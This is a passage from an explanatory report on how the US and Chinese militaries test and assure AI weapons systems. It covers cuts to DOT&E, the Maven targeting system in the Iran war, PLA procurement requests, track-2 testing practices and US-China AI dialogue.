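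The Chinese CICC standard gives 0.8 as an example of the minimum a system might need before combat use, both for judging how dangerous an enemy is and for the share of its warnings that are correct. If a system just met the second minimum, one in five of its warnings would be a false alarm.

Some American methods also allow trade-offs. In the F-16 tests, safety was a hard limit, and no gain in performance could justify flying below the altitude floor. But SABER's formula for rating attacks uses a weighted sum, and the Pentagon's testing manual doesn't require a separate judgment on safety. Even in the runway tests, the retrained network with the best overall score did worse than the others along most of the runway.

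## Does missing assurance stop either military from fielding AI?

The methods described so far keep a bad system out of service only if somebody acts on the results. In the United States, much of that job falls to DOT&E. Congress created the office in 1983 because the M16 rifle had malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York had failed tests, according to a letter from members of Congress to Secretary of War Pete Hegseth (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). DOT&E doesn't decide which weapons enter service, but it reports on their tests directly to the secretary and to Congress, so a service that fields a faulty weapon does so with the faults on record.

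### Fewer independent testers

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. A defense official told DefenseScoop that 94 people had been working there, so the order cut about half the staff. Critics who put the cut at about three-quarters are counting authorized civilian posts, which fell from 126 to 30. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), staffing had partly recovered to 45 positions by September 2025.

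In his memo, quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), Hegseth blamed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" for slowing the delivery of good weapons to troops. He also expected the cuts to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). Members of Congress complain that the department has never given them the analysis behind the decision. A report to Congress on how the cuts had affected testing was overdue in May 2026.

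The number of programs DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 since 2021. Some programs had finished testing, merged or ended, so lack of staff doesn't explain every removal. But the remaining staff told auditors they had more programs to cover, some in fields they didn't know well. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concludes that the cuts reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee the 173 programs still on its list. Canceling a support contract also disrupted the staff's access to test data for about two months.

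Two of the changes probably matter most for AI. DOT&E closed its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. It also oversees only about 15 of the roughly 110 programs in the "middle tier" of acquisition, a route for building prototypes and fielding weapons quickly. Those programs fall outside its formal mandate, and DOT&E staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests. The office is losing half its people, and if it falls back on the duties fixed by law, it will have little time for a new AI system bought this way.

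GAO's evidence shows that oversight has weakened, but it includes no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with a fault that DOT&E would have caught. Such a case would be hard to find because an office with fewer testers documents fewer faults.

Outsiders may now find it harder to learn about the faults that DOT&E does document. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out in March, but the members of Congress write that by July 31 all the unclassified annual reports were no longer on the office's website.

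In the report's introduction, acting director Carroll Quade maintains that the office is still objective and independent. He also supports faster fielding. He wants to break down the divisions between contractors' tests, developmental tests and operational tests, and to use data from early versions that troops already operate. This could reveal faults sooner, while they are cheap to fix, but some testing would then take place after a system is in use.

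### Three people for Responsible AI

The CDAO was short of people too. Its Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). CDAO officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department that month, according to GAO's October review. That is 126 for each person in the division, although the services and agencies are supposed to do most of the work.

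EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that CDAO officials thought the true number of uses was probably higher than 378, and that the division was unlikely to fill its vacancies while the department was restructuring it. The department had moved the whole CDAO under the research and engineering chief in August 2025.

A council meant to help the services and agencies solve Responsible AI problems together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), citing GAO, reports that during the gap the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating work from the 2022 plan and the Air Force struggled to learn what other offices were doing. The council is meeting again, but it has no charter defining members' responsibilities or how often they must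 meet.

GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025, asking each about one AI system or use.

| Question about the chosen AI use | Answers from the ten respondents |
|---|---|
| Do any requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four answered that none did |
| Will anyone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | Seven answered yes; three didn't know |
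| Has your office identified operational risks? | Six answered yes; four answered no |

GAO warns that ten cases are too few to represent 378. The answers also describe plans and requirements, so they don't show how well the systems worked. The requirements still matter, though, because without them testers have no standard for judging whether a system failed.

Responsible AI was already getting too little attention when the new leadership made speed its priority. GAO finished the survey months before the January 2026 strategy, and the council stopped meeting before Hegseth took office. In April 2026, 29 of the 2022 plan's 64 lines of effort were still unfinished. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to write a charter for the council and deal with the staff shortage, but so far it only intends to do so.

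### Maven in the war with Iran

Project Maven began in 2017 as software for finding objects in images and video. Its successor, Palantir's Maven Smart System, also helps commanders manage targets. During Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026, US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through this system. It generated and prioritized about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report cited in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). American forces carried out 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

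A rate of a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how carefully people checked them. A hundred reviewers working eight hours each could spend 48 minutes on every target, while ten would have less than five. A short review might confirm that a building is at the right coordinates without revealing that it has become a school.

The US military tried out Maven before the war. *Air Force Tests Combat Use of Palantir's Maven AI System* (Smith, 2025) describes a Nevada squadron that combined Maven with another AI tool, Maverick, to find out whether the two tools together could improve the speed, scale and accuracy of targeting. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance describes a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon as a testing ground for Maven. These trials show that troops had practiced with the system, but not how often it was wrong or how it performed with Claude.

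No public test report on Maven with Claude appears to exist. DOT&E's 2025 report does not list Maven among its department-wide or Army programs, and the department's manual for testing AI excludes generative models. Testers may have produced a classified evaluation. But as far as the public record shows, the department used a commercial language model to help choose targets in a major war before it had finished writing rules for testing such models.

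After Anthropic tried to enforce limits on how the military used Claude, the number of companies the department authorizes to supply leading models for the most highly classified networks rose from one to eight on May 1. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the department hasn't expanded its evaluation capacity to match. The president's June memorandum made assurance one of its four pillars but named no office to do the work and directed no money to it.

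Kane and Chaudhry support fast adoption and think the department was right to remove many of its old barriers. But they worry that hurried evaluation will undermine adoption, because operators will learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has mapped and will work around it. That may happen with a model that makes obvious mistakes. If a model gives precise coordinates in confident prose, operators might instead trust it too much, which Kane and Chaudhry also fear.

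### Has a bad test stopped an American system?

The nearest public example is the US Navy's uncrewed boats, which had a series of accidents during tests in the summer of 2025, including a crash off California. Jeans reported for Reuters that the Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the companies supplying the boats' autonomy software. DroneXL's *US Navy drone boat program faces crashes* (2025) reports that the failures came from software errors and from breakdowns in communication between the boats' own controls and the autonomy software. Rescuers had to help one person. L3Harris stood by the safety and integrity of its products.

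This shows that a supplier can lose work when its system fails in testing. It is weaker evidence that assurance can keep an AI system out of service, because the pause affected one contract rather than the Navy's whole plan for autonomous boats, and it is unclear whether a trained model caused any of the errors. These failures were also impossible to ignore, because a boat that crashes is useless to the Navy as well as dangerous to people nearby. A drone that finds every tank but also reports a few dozen trucks as tanks would still be useful, so commanders' only reason to stop using it would be the danger to people.

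Other delays are harder to interpret. The January 2026 strategy's priority projects missed their July deadline for first demonstrations, and the department has not said publicly where they stand. Testers may have found problems, but slow contracts or missing data could also explain the delay. Reviewers did stop the boarding of a Chinese ship that was planned because of a chatbot's false report, but that prevented a single operation rather than keeping the chatbot out of use.

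Wikipedia's *Project Maven* article claims more directly that CDAO officials held back AI before 2025 because of concerns about safety and reliability, and that this then stopped. If true, this would be the best evidence that missing assurance once slowed American fielding. But the claim doesn't identify any system that officials held back or any test that such a system failed, so it is only a lead for further research.

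No public record clearly shows the US military canceling a trained model because of its error rate. It may have happened, since program offices can quietly drop a prototype and test results for weapons are often classified. Deployments are much better documented than refusals to deploy.

### What the PLA asked companies to build

The best evidence of what China's military is trying to buy is its own requests for proposals. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find the requests, translated them with the model, and read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese originals.

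The study focuses on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. Most requests were for small contracts, and many gave the winner only three to six months from signing to finish the work. One was for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to spot camouflaged people, help missiles tell targets from background clutter, or assess bomb damage from drone images.

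Probasco and colleagues interpret short deadlines, such as three months, as a sign of prototyping, though they could seem alarming given the earlier calculations about how many trials a recognizer needs. The PLA seems to be ordering many cheap experiments to find out what works, and it probably expects some to fail. Building a tank recognizer in three months would be careful engineering if the PLA then tested it for a year, but not if it gave the recognizer straight to a missile brigade. The requests don't show which happens.

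Some requests set strict performance standards, especially for cameras guarding military bases:

- an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million;
- up to 97% accuracy in identifying a person from a picture taken 60 degrees to the side;
- detection of people and small drones more than three kilometers away;
- real-time tracking of at least 350 vehicles at once.

A supplier would struggle to prove that it meets the first standard. If the rate means the chance of wrongly matching two different people in a single comparison, the supplier would need about 30 million comparisons without an error to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10 million. It could get that many by comparing photographs of 7,750 people with one another, but the comparisons wouldn't be independent, because one ordinary-looking face might resemble hundreds of others.

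Even at that error rate, a large database would produce false matches. Another request required enough storage for five million faces. A system that compared each stranger at the gate with all five million would have about a 39% chance of wrongly matching that stranger to someone.

Other clauses show that PLA buyers sometimes specify how well AI must perform and what it must resist. In one request, the buyer asked for communications with "high reliability", and in another, for facial recognition that can't be spoofed with a photograph or mask. A request for software to detect deepfakes also called for three benchmark datasets, so the buyer was evidently thinking about how to test the product. None of the study's examples limits how many civilian objects a targeting system may mistake for military ones.

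That omission is weak evidence, because the study wasn't designed to find safety clauses. It also leaves out classified requests, mostly excludes robots and autonomous vehicles, and found no requests for major weapons. The requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues don't cite individual ones, partly because they are sensitive. Other researchers therefore can't easily check them.

A request for proposals shows that the PLA intended to buy a system but, as Probasco and colleagues point out, not whether a company delivered it, whether it passed its tests or whether soldiers use it. These requests therefore can't establish whether missing assurance stops the PLA from fielding AI. If a PLA unit discarded a target recognizer because it confused trucks with tanks, the original request would look the same as one that led to a system now in service. There appears to be no public case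 of the PLA delaying or canceling an AI system because of a test result, and no public Chinese account of AI in combat comparable to those of Maven in Iran.

### Will China cut corners to catch up?

Many Americans expect China to test its military AI less carefully than the United States does. They reason that China believes it is behind, needs to catch up to compete economically and militarily, and will therefore take more risks and skimp on testing. Sam Bresnick, who studied the Chinese journal articles on military AI and co-wrote the procurement study, describes this view in the podcast *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick* (McBrien, Bresnick and Patja, 2024).

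Bresnick asked people in government and the private sector why they believed this, but no one cited an official Chinese document or authoritative scholarship. He also encountered a claim, circulating in Washington without a source, that China was spending $100 billion a year on AI. When his colleagues investigated, they arrived at a figure closer to $10 billion.

The Chinese experts Bresnick read did think their country was behind, and some thought the gap was growing, but that doesn't mean the PLA will test less. The PLA hasn't fought a major war for decades, so it has little chance to discover its weapons' faults in combat, which gives it a reason to test more. The PLA deputy brigade commander who opposed lowering test standards had a similar worry about losing battles.

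Bresnick showed that the people making the claim couldn't support it, but he didn't show that the PLA tests its AI well. The experts he read complained about missing standards and inadequate test methods. A PLA unit could field a badly tested recognizer because nobody knew how to test it properly. The truck drivers would be in just as much danger as if the unit had rushed, but the remedy would be better test methods, and persuading Beijing to be more patient wouldn't help.

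The short deadlines in the 2026 procurement study, which came out after the podcast, are the best new evidence for the claim. They show that the PLA is in a hurry to experiment, but not that it cuts corners. Showing that would require an order waiving tests, an accident report, or a record of a system entering service without the assessments that the 2022 regulations require.

The same reasoning fits the United States at least as well. Under Hegseth's strategy, his department accepts more risk for the sake of speed, and it has cut its independent testers. These steps are public, while any similar Chinese ones might be secret, so they aren't evidence that the United States is the more careless of the two. They do show that a military can decide testing takes too long even when it isn't behind.

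Each military can also hurry because it believes the other is hurrying. Probasco and colleagues write that China's fast acquisition should give Washington more reason to reform its own, along with conditions for adopting AI responsibly. That is reasonable advice if the reforms remove paperwork. But if officials use Chinese deadlines to justify dropping tests, they will be assuming that China drops tests to meet those deadlines, which nobody has shown.

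### Does slow testing cost lives?

Hegseth made the case for speed in a November 2025 speech: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance that the department will buy something that doesn't work well. He didn't explain operational risk in that sentence, but the idea is that troops are in danger while they wait for better equipment. If a new drone can spot ambushes, for example, soldiers have to drive without its warnings while it is being tested.

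This argument is serious, and a tester who ignores it will keep asking for more trials. Senator Warren gave the critics' answer in June 2025, when she wrote that cutting DOT&E would itself "cost service members' lives" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). Troops may trust a system because it has been issued to them, and then find its faults in battle. POGO, a group that monitors government waste and misconduct, points out in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* that DOT&E has dropped operational testing of the Army's new rifle, although rifle failures helped lead to the office's creation.

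Former senior officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* thought the cuts could speed up fielding, but at the risk of losing independent oversight.

Whether a military should field a system before testing it depends on the system. Suppose a drone would save two soldiers a month and a proper test takes three months, so six soldiers would die during the wait. Suppose also that there is a one-in-five chance the drone has a hidden fault that the test would catch. If the fault would kill 20 people before anyone fixed it, fielding the drone untested would kill four people on average, so fielding it immediately would save more lives than waiting. If the fault would kill 50, the average would be ten, and testing first would save more lives.

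The department can sometimes field a system while it continues testing. It could give the drone to a few units, restrict it to the desert where testers have already tried it, and keep testing it elsewhere. Bringing testers in early can also save time, but according to the August 2026 letter, GAO had found that the policies covering most of the department's weapons spending largely omitted this practice.

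Both sides in this dispute talk mostly about the lives of American troops. Hegseth promised to deliver weapons to them faster, and his critics in Congress warn about "service members' safety". If the 20 people killed by the drone's hidden fault were truck drivers, their deaths would not matter to either argument as stated, and fielding the drone untested would seem harmless.

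## Have Chinese and American experts agreed on how to test military AI?

Chinese and American experts have unofficially agreed on general practices. In December 2024, they and experts from India and Europe completed a non-binding white paper with 22 practices for testing weapons and related military systems that depend heavily on AI. The paper came out of nearly two years of discussion and revision in a "track 2" dialogue, in which participants don't represent their governments.

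*Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a summary from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the talks as academic-to-academic. Earlier meetings included academics and former officials from the United States, China and an international delegation with members from Europe, Asia, Russia and elsewhere. They had worked in the military, diplomacy, intelligence, computer science, business and law. CNAS doesn't name them, so readers can't tell whether any of the Chinese participants had experience testing weapons for the PLA.

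The experts wanted to find out whether they could reach a consensus, which gave them a reason to leave out anything they couldn't agree on. The summary doesn't mention what they dropped.

### The 22 practices

A longer text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (testing, evaluation, verification and validation), sets out the same practices in more detail. It has no date or named author and may be a draft. Ten practices cover design and development, five cover deployment, and seven cover standards, incidents and building confidence between countries.

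Many of the first fifteen would be familiar to testers in either country. Engineers should plan tests from the start of a project and use data as close as possible to real conditions. They should test the whole system as well as its parts, check that simulations are valid, and have red teams look for errors nobody anticipated. Testing should continue until a system is retired, including before each move to a different environment.

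The experts also covered generative AI, which the Pentagon's testing manual excludes. They wanted testers to pay special attention to the known limitations of language models. The longer text also requires testers to show that errors in critical decision support and weapon control stay within "negligible limits", but it gives no number, so someone would have to specify one. If the limit were one error in 10,000 trials, testers would need about 30,000 trials without an error to be 95% confident of meeting it.

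They also wanted testers to identify catastrophic errors in advance, especially in strategic command and control, and work out how to prevent, detect and correct them. A false warning of a missile attack would presumably be one such error.

The last seven practices are mostly for governments, which should share lessons, publish parts of their approach to testing, and consider common standards for investigating "high consequence incidents". They should also consider which practices could become legally or politically binding. Until they have more experience with military AI, they should follow the precautionary principle and respond to uncertain effects with "caution, pause, and review". Thirteen months later, the US AI strategy took nearly the opposite position, that moving too slowly was the greater risk.

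### Is safety a separate aim?

The experts' stated goal was to make military AI operate "more safely, securely and responsibly". It doesn't include performance, whereas under the Pentagon's manual a system is judged mainly by whether troops can fight with it. So in their goals, at least, the experts treated safety as more than a by-product of performance.

Some of the practices are clearly about safety or law, such as analyzing hazards before a system moves to a new setting and making sure lawyers can review whether its use would be lawful. Others are about performance, such as checking that fielded systems still meet their "performance goals". Neither text calls for a separate judgment on safety or defines safety, security or responsibility. A Chinese translator would need to distinguish safety from security carefully, because *anquan* can mean either.

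The largest omission is harm to bystanders. Both texts use the word "civilian" only for things like standards and leaders, never for people a weapon might kill. The legal reviews offer some protection, but mistaking a civilian truck for a military one in good faith doesn't necessarily violate the law of war. A testing office could therefore follow all 22 practices without measuring how often a system makes that mistake.

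The experts also set no acceptable error rates and gave nobody the authority to reject a system. Under the longer text, commanders and civilian leaders should receive enough information to oversee the system, but they could still field it after seeing bad test results. In CNAS's summary, only the first practice contains the word "must".

Another unofficial dialogue, between Brookings and Tsinghua CISS, has dealt with civilians directly. The two institutions, which produced the glossaries of military AI terms, had held 14 rounds of talks by June 2026. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint piece by members of both delegations, Sisson begins with the danger that military AI will harm civilians. She suggests that the two governments rank the ways an AI crisis could start, perhaps by how severely each would affect civilians.

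Replying from the Chinese side in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025) agreed with Sisson that the two countries have a special responsibility to prevent such harm. Her CISS colleague Sun Chenghao proposed logging AI errors by type and effect, such as when an autonomous drone misidentifies a target. Such a log would record the trucks that the white paper's practices could miss. Neither speaks for the PLA, but their replies show that Chinese participants in these talks are also concerned about protecting civilians.

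### Could sharing safety methods help an enemy?

If American testers explained to Chinese testers a good way to discover that a target recognizer works only at noon, the PLA's drone would mistake fewer trucks for tanks at dusk, but it would also find more American tanks.

Imbrie and Kania describe this dilemma in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, a policy brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They feared that militaries would rush to deploy unsafe or untested AI to gain an advantage. Working together on safety could reduce the risk of accidents and strategic miscalculation, but it could also make machine learning more reliable and so help a rival deploy military AI faster and more effectively.

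How much sharing assurance methods helps a rival depends on whether the rival waits for assurance before it fields a weapon. If it does, sharing removes a source of delay. If it fields weapons regardless, sharing won't bring them into service much sooner, though it may still make them better. Imbrie and Kania left to other researchers the question of how much different countries care about safety and reliability when fielding weapons. Researchers still can't answer it for the PLA from the public record, and can answer it only partly for the United States.

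Even when sharing helps a rival field a weapon sooner, bystanders may be better off. Suppose a rival's drone would enter service in three years without help and wrongly report 50 trucks a year as tanks. With help, it would enter service in two years and wrongly report 10 a year. Over the next five years, the drone would endanger 100 trucks without help and 30 with it, but the army whose tanks it hunts would face a better drone a year earlier. A government that considered only its own troops would refuse to share, but it might agree if it also considered the truck drivers.

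One reply is that much of this knowledge is already public. The formula behind the 299 error-free trials is standard statistics. The Pentagon has published its manual and guidebooks on testing AI, DARPA released GARD's tools to everyone, and Chinese authors study American practice. The United States would therefore give up little by discussing general methods. It might learn more than it revealed, because the PLA's detailed testing rules are secret, but the PLA could refuse for that same reason.

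Former officials argue in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This may persuade skeptics in Washington, but a Chinese security official would worry about giving the US that insight.

### What could they share at low risk?

Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, replied to Sisson with a list of measures to explore, including an exchange of principles for testing AI in surveillance, command and weapons, along with documented processes "(not code)". Kahl expected even modest agreements to be difficult. A drone with AI looks much like a drone without it, so neither country could easily check what the other was doing, and inspections thorough enough to find out might expose weaknesses or help spies.

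Chinese experts are at least as cautious. Xiao wants each country to define which areas are too sensitive for cooperation and to begin with less sensitive ones, such as safety principles and best practices. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Qi Haotian of Peking University thinks the countries could "perhaps even, in the future" share, within limits, some testing practices and information about the safety of algorithms. Sun, another contributor, is more cautious and would build on principles the governments have already accepted "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation".

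| What they could share | Who has suggested it | What a rival might gain |
|---|---|---|
| A common list of types of failure and incident | Kahl | Almost nothing |
| Testing principles and documented processes | Kahl; Qi, as a possibility for the future | Better test plans, though many American ones are already public |
| Safety lessons from AI-enabled exercises announced in advance | Kahl | Some knowledge of what the systems can do |
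| Basic facts about an AI incident while it is happening | Qi | Evidence that a particular system failed |
| Code | Kahl excludes it | Ways to copy the system or defeat it |

The first two rows carry the least risk. Test data and red-team results belong near the bottom because a rival could use them to learn which disguises work.

It is harder to decide whether methods for resisting deception are safe to share. If the United States helped China build recognizers that can identify disguised targets, American tanks would be harder to hide, but the recognizers would also be harder to trick into attacking trucks. A government could share the general finding, already public, that defenses need testing against an informed attacker, and keep secret the specific attacks it has found.

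Under Qi's unusually specific proposal for incidents, the two sides would exchange the time window, the affected sector, how confident they are about who is responsible, any signs of faked data, and what they are doing to contain the problem. They would use the channel to find out whether something had gone wrong and leave blame for later.

### What have the governments discussed?

China and the US held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Sun, the talks covered the risks of AI, global governance and other shared concerns. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, call the results of the two countries' official talks modest. They consider the most significant result to be the November 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions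 to use nuclear weapons.

That statement settles who makes the decision but doesn't address how either country should test the software that warns a president of an attack. A false warning could lead a human to make the wrong decision.

Camp and Bachman, writing in April 2025 for Sandia National Laboratories, a US government nuclear weapons laboratory, proposed building on the statement with official talks about military AI. The two governments have since discussed AI more broadly. After meeting in Busan in 2025, both sides said they would continue to cooperate on AI, and in Beijing in May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new government dialogue on it. The first session took place during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which cites China's commerce ministry. Weapons testers probably had little part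 in it.

During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that they also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that public statements didn't cover who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert.

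It is also unclear whether the channel covers military systems. The channel might not have helped when a chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo in the spring of 2026, because the Americans didn't know there had been an incident until a review caught the error. For the channel to help, they would have had to ask Beijing about the cargo while they still believed the report.

On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Weapons testing has apparently not come up. Testing models before release could still matter to the military, since American forces used a commercial language model to help choose targets in Iran. But a general evaluation wouldn't show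 how often a model mistakes a school for a military building when it works from a particular army's data.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent gave two descriptions of an agreement on military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). One was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other was that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second is much weaker, since a general could order an attack and then let a drone swarm choose every target. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

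AsiaOne's account doesn't mention testing, but the promise is hard to keep without testing. Sun has warned that in many supposedly supervised systems, humans do little more than give formal approval. One of the 22 practices addresses this problem. Under the longer text, testers should determine how well, and to what extent, human operators can supervise an AI system in operational conditions.
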